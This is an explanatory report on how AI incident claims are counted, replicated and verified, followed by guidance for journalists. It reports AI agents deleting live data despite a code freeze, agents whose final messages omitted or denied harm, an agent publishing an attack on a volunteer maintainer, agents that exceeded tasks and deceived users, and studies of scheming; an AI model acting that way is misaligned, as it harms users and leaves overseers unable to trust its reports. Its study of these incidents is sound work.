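Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report can be wrong. Somebody may have doctored the screenshot. The user may have exaggerated or lied about the context of a genuine transcript. The behavior may be an ordinary error that looks like scheming. Or the transcript may come from an experiment.

The main protection against all four is the scoring prompt, which instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to penalize jokes, advertising and unclear context, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. But the model received only the post, so it could judge whether a story was coherent but not whether it had happened, and a careful forgery could still pass. The researchers accept that some reports may be inauthentic. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines, and a pattern across many reports can be worth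 investigating even though nobody can vouch for each one.

The researchers trust links more than screenshots. A user can publish a chatbot conversation as a page on the chatbot company's website, and they write that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". That is true of the words on the page, which the user can't edit, but it doesn't show that the incident is real.

A chatbot's reply can depend on text that the shared page doesn't show, such as standing instructions that the user saved in the settings, or notes from earlier conversations. In one of the study's examples, Google's Gemini mentioned a user's past work with a programming tool, drawing on stored personal information rather than the conversation. A prankster could save the instruction "when I ask about my files, confess that you deleted them to protect yourself", ask an innocent question about their files and share the link.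 The page would show a real reply from the model, confessing to something the user had made up.

A link also doesn't show whether the files ever existed. Several of the study's incidents rest partly on an AI system's admission of what it had done, and such statements are unreliable. Wang and colleagues, who built the replications, found that in 77 of 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied that harm. Links cover only chatbot conversations, while evidence about agents that run commands on a computer usually comes as screenshots, which anyone can edit.

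### The 4.9-fold rise

The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number that reacted negatively to AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the rise in incidents.

As with any incident count, more use or better reporting could still account for much of the rise. OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, came out in November 2025. If people were running five times as many agent sessions by the end of the period, incidents per session would hardly have changed, but only the companies know how many sessions there were.

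The Centre has continued counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number. 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the exact figures as 306 and 158. The earlier study had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12. July could still be a record for a calendar month, but its rate of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the earlier rate of 10.0. If the method stayed the same, the daily rate roughly halved and then nearly doubled within five months, which doesn't look like steady growth.

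Common Dreams, a news site, dropped the study's most important qualifier, "related", when it wrote that the researchers had uncovered "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that scheming does seem to occur in some cases but is difficult to establish conclusively in any single one.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The one incident that scored 8, an attack on a maintainer of the Matplotlib charting library, is also the best documented. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, closed the request because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent's account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison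 (2026) recorded at the time in *12th February 2026*.

GitHub, which hosts the project, kept a public record of the exchange, so nobody disputes that the post appeared. It is still uncertain whether the agent decided to write the post or its owner asked for it.

The main evidence is the timing of the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, but weaker evidence about whose idea the post was, because a single message from the owner in the eighth hour would have left the pattern unchanged.

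The owner came forward anonymously six days later. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared, and that they usually told the agent to respond without asking them. They also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included "Don't stand down" and called the agent a "scientific programming God", but didn't tell it to attack anyone. The agent's blog carried the same file without its last few lines, but this is only limited support for the owner's account because the owner could also post to the blog.

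Shambaugh, the victim, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The study's scoring prompt gives 0 to most behavior that a user deliberately engineered, so his estimate implies a 25% chance that the study's highest-scoring incident should not have counted.

Other accounts express different levels of confidence. The incident title in AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) says the agent "allegedly" published the post. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* states that an AI agent wrote it "as retribution". Shambaugh's own article opens by saying the agent acted "autonomously" and gives the 75% figure only much further down.

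### Checking 253 reports against their sources

Wang and colleagues' audit, which caught the false story about the Swedish television season, covered AI agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents searched the web for these incidents, and another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's account.

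| Result of the check | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source confirmed the record | 168 | 66% |
| Source confirmed it after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Source contradicted it | 2 | 1% |
| No source confirmed it | 7 | 3% |

Most corrections were to a number, a date or the name of a model, so wrong details were far more common in this collection than incidents that never happened. Some of these wrong details may have come from the agents that compiled the records rather than from the press.

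The 1% can't be taken as the error rate for AI stories in general, because the searches favored incidents that had left a trail of documents. An invented screenshot that nobody investigated would be less likely to turn up. "Confirmed" means only that the record matches its best source, which may be wrong or disputed. For example, the 244 confirmed incidents must include the disputed Kiro outage at Amazon, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt it, and they rebuilt only incidents they had verified.

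### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr while working on a project for the company. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, which left little doubt that it had happened. The report blamed the agent's use of the same database for development work and the live site, but outsiders could not check this.

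Wang and colleagues tested that cause with a system they call ROGUE-AI. They built an imitation of the project, with invented data, on a computer with no outside connection. The agent's instructions declared a code freeze, and the user reported a broken search function. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check a repair, but here it would erase 1,206 records because the tests used the live database. They also built a control version that differed only in that its tests used a temporary database.

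They then compared how often each model caused harm in the two versions:

effect = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

Here h is the harm, the loss of the live records, and H is the hazard reported as its cause, the shared database. The symbol ¬H means the hazard is absent. "Do" means the researchers set the condition themselves. Comparing real companies instead could have mixed up the causes, because companies that share a database might also be careless in other ways.

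Agents erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, an estimated effect of about 50 percentage points. If agents erased records half the time with or without the shared database, the chance of seeing no erasures in 15 control sessions would be about 1 in 33,000 (0.5^15).

The models behind that average behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never erased the records in 60 repeated sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the task in their companies' own coding products, where both asked for permission and erased nothing. Most of the deletions probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

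The experiment shows that a shared database can lead some current models to make this mistake. It is weaker evidence about what happened in July 2025, when the agent was probably running on an older model and may have taken different steps before the deletion.

### What the 89% includes

The researchers built 108 replications in the same way, and all five models caused harm much more often when the blamed cause was present.

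| Model | Sessions with harm, blamed cause present | Sessions with harm, blamed cause removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%). The five models reproduced it in 57 of these in the main runs, and older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23 with the same setup. The other 16 worked only after the researchers revised the replication, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

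A replication counted as successful if at least one session with the blamed cause ended in harm. If a hazard causes harm in only 5% of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 15 sessions is 54% (1 − 0.95^15). The incident version and the control differed by a statistically clear margin in 32 of the 108 replications (30%). Still, even one harmful session is some evidence for the blamed cause when the control sessions almost never end in harm. The results from older models are also relevant, since the original incidents often involved models of that age.

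The 12 failed replications don't show that the original reports were false. In one, which recreated a version of the Kiro outage, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 sessions. But the press reports include little of the conversation and computer output that came before the deletion, so the researchers had to guess at them. Even a successful replication would not have settled the dispute with Amazon, because it would have shown only that an agent could delete the environment.

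### Scheming or an ordinary mistake?

The transcripts from X include many incidents in which an agent deleted something it should have kept. The replications suggest that these may be mistakes, although they look like disobedience. Wang and colleagues found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in their catalog had no attacker, and that the agents had usually missed an ordinary hazard while doing what they were asked.

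In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting. When the researchers added a note after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused it in only 1 of 40 sessions. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm rates were between 83% and 98%. An agent secretly trying to delete the data would have no reason to stop when told that the data would disappear.

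Ignorance of a hazard doesn't explain every incident reported on X. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often went ahead even when a warning appeared just before the harmful step. Ignorance also can't explain an agent that falsely claims to have saved files, or one that publishes an attack on a volunteer.

### AI systems as judges

Both studies use language models to check reports about language models. In Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored every post on X that passed the first filter, including many about Claude. They give no evidence that this biased the scores, but their test on 52 posts was not designed to detect such bias.

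Wang and colleagues took more precautions. A model from a different company reviewed each replication, and ordinary code rather than a model decided whether harm had occurred. To check the replications further, they had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rates were similar, with harm in 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions that worked and 11 of 33 for the originals. But the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

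### What logs would add

Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of agent incidents need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Each of the main cases lacks information that such records could provide.

| Case | What outsiders can't tell | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chatbot link | Whether the user planted the behavior | Saved instructions and stored notes that the model received |
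| Matplotlib | Whether the owner asked for the post | Messages between the owner and the agent |
| Replit | What the agent had read before it deleted the data | Tool outputs, commands and the model's version |
| Kiro | Whether the tool or an engineer chose the deletion | Commands, with the account that issued each one |

Companies' logs could also supply the missing number behind the 4.9-fold rise, the total number of sessions.

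METR read the agents' messages and transcripts from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and learned how it began. An agent with an impossible task had opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and 700 of them joined the attack.

Wang and colleagues then tested part of that account. They gave 70 agents a task that 35 of them could not finish because they lacked a key. When a line in the configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted. The logs had shown that the agents used a board, and the experiment showed that listing one was enough to get some of them to post. Neither shows how often agents elsewhere would do the same.

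Logs are useful only if agents leave them intact. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. That is reassuring, but an agent that had erased its records would be much less likely to end up on the list.

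## How journalists can verify an AI incident claim

METR could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI supplied them. A reporter who sees a viral post about an AI agent doesn't have that access but can ask the people involved for their records and compare them, though newsrooms often publish without asking.

### What newsrooms do with unverified claims

In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015), the journalist Craig Silverman tracked 1,660 articles about 113 rumors from late 2014. Most repeated the rumor without adding any reporting. One rumor, that Islamist militants had seized 11 airliners at Tripoli airport, came from a single article with unnamed sources. It spread to outlets on four continents, but only the fact-checking site Snopes examined whether it was true.

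Outlets also tended to drop a rumor once it had been confirmed or disproved. All ten outlets that covered a true rumor that Hewlett-Packard would split in two reported the outcome, but only two of ten did so for a false rumor that Islamic State fighters had been caught at the Mexican border. Silverman's team chose which rumors to follow, so these figures don't describe the news as a whole.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which a psychiatric crisis, often a suicide, followed chatbot use. Of the 61 articles whose evidence the researchers could classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical records. Only 4 of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but they can't by themselves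 establish what caused a death. The researchers didn't investigate the cases, so their figures don't show how many articles were wrong.

A newsroom could be too quick to believe both a company's denial and a frightening screenshot. The media researcher Felix Simon said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that journalists tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasizes cautionary stories about AI more than stories of innovation.

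### The checks

A reporter should start by finding whoever made the claim first, because that person is the most likely to have the evidence and later versions may have added to the story. In September 2026, a story spread that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) traced it to a Reddit post that was no longer available. In November, Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026) listed the deletion as an established fact. The developer may well have been telling the truth, but the later article was no better evidence than the missing post.

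A reporter has to establish whether the AI was in ordinary use, in a test or in a staged demonstration. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* noted that the story of the drone that killed its operator didn't explain what kind of simulation was involved, which AI program had gone wrong, or whether the government ran it. The colonel later said there had been no simulation, so asking him to name the program would probably have uncovered the mistake.

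A screenshot of one alarming message can't show whether the user asked for it, so the reporter needs the full transcript, the model's name and version, and any standing instructions. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* could only describe the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer as "likely prompted by its operator", which the operator denied. If a user can't export a conversation, they can reload it during a video call and scroll through it. Reloading normally removes any edits made in the browser.

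The person affected has to confirm the harm, because the AI system can be wrong about it. After Replit's coding agent deleted the SaaStr database, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could undo the deletion. Analytics India Magazine reported this as fact. But Replit's chief executive said the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes a Fast Company article reporting that Replit recovered the data.

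Reporters should also follow up a few days later, since the damage may turn out to be smaller or larger than it first seemed. In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross reported that he recovered them from earlier versions kept by Dropbox, a file storage service. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, mentioned only the loss.

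Next, the reporter should ask the company a question that it can answer from its records, such as "Did your agent issue a delete command in this session at 10:14 on Tuesday?" This is harder to answer vaguely than "Is your agent safe?", which the company can answer with a sentence about its commitment to safety. The user has to supply the session's details and give the company permission to discuss them.

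An expert with no stake in the outcome can suggest explanations that neither the user nor the company has considered. The company's competitors, lawyers in a related case and anyone selling protection against the problem all have a stake. Chung and colleagues found that most of the articles they reviewed quoted an expert, but that reporters often mixed experts with legal advocates. It helps to ask the expert what else could have produced the transcript, because asking whether AI is dangerous will get a quotation but no evidence about the incident.

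Finally, the reporter should list the sources for each part of the claim and cross out any that depend on another. Local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) said that limited access or skills often force them to rely on other people's reporting. Relying on it may be unavoidable, but it doesn't add an independent source.

### An invented post, checked step by step

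Suppose a viral screenshot shows an AI agent writing, "I deleted the client folder. I should have asked first." The caption reads, "AI just wiped out an entire company." The post, the firm and everything in this table are invented.

| Check | What the reporter learns | Headline this would justify |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | There is a screenshot with a caption | None |
| First source | An office manager at a surveying firm posted the screenshot on a forum and complained about one lost folder; a stranger added the caption | None, unless the post is spreading widely: "Viral AI post began as complaint about one lost folder" |
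| Test or ordinary use | The manager says the agent was working on the firm's real files | "Office manager says AI agent deleted client files" |
| Transcript, version, instructions | The manager approved a list of old folders to delete, and the client folder wasn't on it | "AI agent deleted folder user hadn't approved, transcript indicates" |
| Person affected | The firm's owner confirms that 2,100 files vanished; a contractor restored all but 40 from a backup | "Surveying firm recovers most files it says AI agent deleted" |
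| Company | The agent's maker finds the delete command in its logs and says the manager had given the agent access to the whole drive | "AI agent deleted surveying firm's files, maker confirms" |
| Independent expert | An approved folder contained a shortcut to the client folder, and the agent followed it | "AI agent followed shortcut and deleted wrong files" |
| Count of independent sources | The manager's transcript and the maker's logs both show what the agent did; 30 articles repeating the post add nothing | Unchanged |

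The transcript and the logs both come from the maker's software, so they aren't fully independent. But the manager saved the transcript before the maker knew of the complaint, so the maker probably didn't alter both.

The caption was false, but an AI agent did delete files nobody had told it to delete. A reporter who stopped after learning that a stranger wrote the caption might have called the story a hoax. If the maker's logs had shown that a person deleted the folder, the reporter should have given that as the cause in the headline. If the manager had never replied, the reporter could have said only that the claim was unconfirmed.

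### What headline wording can and cannot do

*SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* cites a finding that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline, so careful text can't make up for a careless headline. Silverman found that the headline and text didn't match in 213 of 1,660 articles, about 13%. For 77 of the 113 rumors, at least one outlet's headline declared the rumor true when the text only repeated it.

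The mismatch can even occur within one headline. In its headline about the Swedish television season, Tom's Hardware wrote that an AI agent "reportedly" deleted the edit, then stated that the agent had "wiped the finished season".

Question headlines are a poor way to report unverified claims. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner has some basis for it and treat the question itself as evidence. They studied questions asked in conversation, but Silverman describes related work by Wegner on news headlines, which found that insinuating questions did about as much harm whether people thought they came from The New York Times or the National Enquirer. A headline asking whether an AI agent deleted a television season may leave many readers thinking that it did.

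Hedging words also have limits. Of 655 hedged headlines in Silverman's collection, 29% used "report" or a variant such as "reportedly". Drawing on Wegner's account of how people process qualified statements, Silverman suggests that readers take in the claim first and the qualification afterward, if at all. In Chung and colleagues' review, "alleged" was the main causal wording in 23 of the 34 articles based on chat logs and in 6 of the 7 based on lawsuits, so readers could not use the word to tell whether a claim came from a screenshot or a court filing.

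Cautious reporting need not make readers lose interest. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomized trial of press release wording, found that cautious claims and clear caveats were unlikely to make a story less newsworthy and could carry through to news headlines. The trial covered health research, where reporters can copy wording from a press release. Viral AI posts are seldom worded as carefully, so reporters have to add the caution themselves.

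The safest headline usually states only what somebody has confirmed. "TV4 postpones reality show, citing technical breakdown" would have been accurate on the first day of the Swedish story and would have remained so whether an agent or a person had deleted the edit.

### Updating and correcting a published story

Corrections reach fewer people than the original story. BuzzFeed's first article about a woman who claimed to have had a third breast implanted drew more than 30,000 shares. Two revised versions that called the claim a hoax drew just over 5,000 in total. Silverman attributes such gaps partly to newsrooms' putting less effort into promoting corrections. An outlet that shared a story with its social media followers should therefore share the correction with them too.

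Silverman also found outlets that debunked a story in the text but added only "Updated" to the headline. Outlets should rewrite the headline and add a dated note explaining the change. The top of the article should also say what really happened, since the experiments on corrections suggest that a replacement explanation works better than a bare denial. An outlet that publishes a separate follow-up should link to it from the original, because search engines will keep showing the original to readers.

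It also helps to tell the outlets and databases that relied on the story. The explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent.

A retraction should specify which part was wrong. Ars Technica withdrew its Matplotlib article after Scott Shambaugh pointed out that it quoted things he had never said, according to a Futurism article in the AI Incident Database. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) explained that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and that a review of recent work had found no further problems. Because the agent's attack on Shambaugh was real, a reader who heard only about the retraction could have wrongly concluded that the attack never happened.

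A call to Shambaugh would have caught the error before publication. Such errors are common in articles written with AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found invented claims in 41 of 100 articles that software had classified as AI-generated and in 5 of 100 classified as human-written.

### Objections to strict verification

Silverman argues that adding some verification often takes minutes rather than hours. Editors may still object that these checks take days, while a rumor can do most of its spreading within minutes. In one morning, a reporter can often find the first post and ask whether the event was a test, then publish what the evidence supports so far. Forlini's July 2026 article on the Hugging Face attack did this well. It set out what the companies had disclosed and what was still unknown, including exactly when OpenAI had realized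 that its models were responsible.

Waiting in silence can also leave readers misinformed. Silverman found that the more careful outlets generally avoided spreading rumors but made little effort to debunk them, which left readers with the versions from less careful outlets.

Companies may refuse to help. Of the 60 articles in Chung and colleagues' review with a recorded company response, 17 had "no comment" as the response. Tech Policy Press blames "intentional opacity" at technology companies for much of what the public doesn't know about chatbots and mental health. A refusal is weak evidence about whether a claim is true, because a company may decline to discuss true and false claims alike. If journalists publish the exact question, readers can at least see what the company declined to answer.

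The company is rarely the only one with records. The victim's computer, backup service or IT contractor may have some, and lawsuits can make internal documents public. If none of these is available, the article should present the AI's role as unconfirmed. A company's refusal alone shouldn't stop publication.

The most serious objection is that strict standards could silence people who have only a screenshot. A teenager or a small trader may have no other evidence, while wealthy firms keep logs and employ lawyers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that media coverage may already reflect some harmed groups more than others. If newsrooms had rejected every case based mainly on chat logs or screenshots, more than half of the articles that Chung and colleagues could classify would have gone unpublished.

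The reporter should be responsible for these checks. Someone with a screenshot may not realize that they can export the conversation, or that an email they sent to a colleague that morning helps establish the time. A reporter can help them find these records, and can publish their story, attributing the account to them, when it is consistent, the harm is confirmed and the company has had a chance to respond. A reporter can take the person seriously and still mention other possible causes. An existing illness, for example, doesn't show that a chatbot played no part in a crisis.

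Some true accounts will still fail these checks, so a newsroom can keep the accounts that fail on file and revisit them if someone else independently reports the same fault in the same product.
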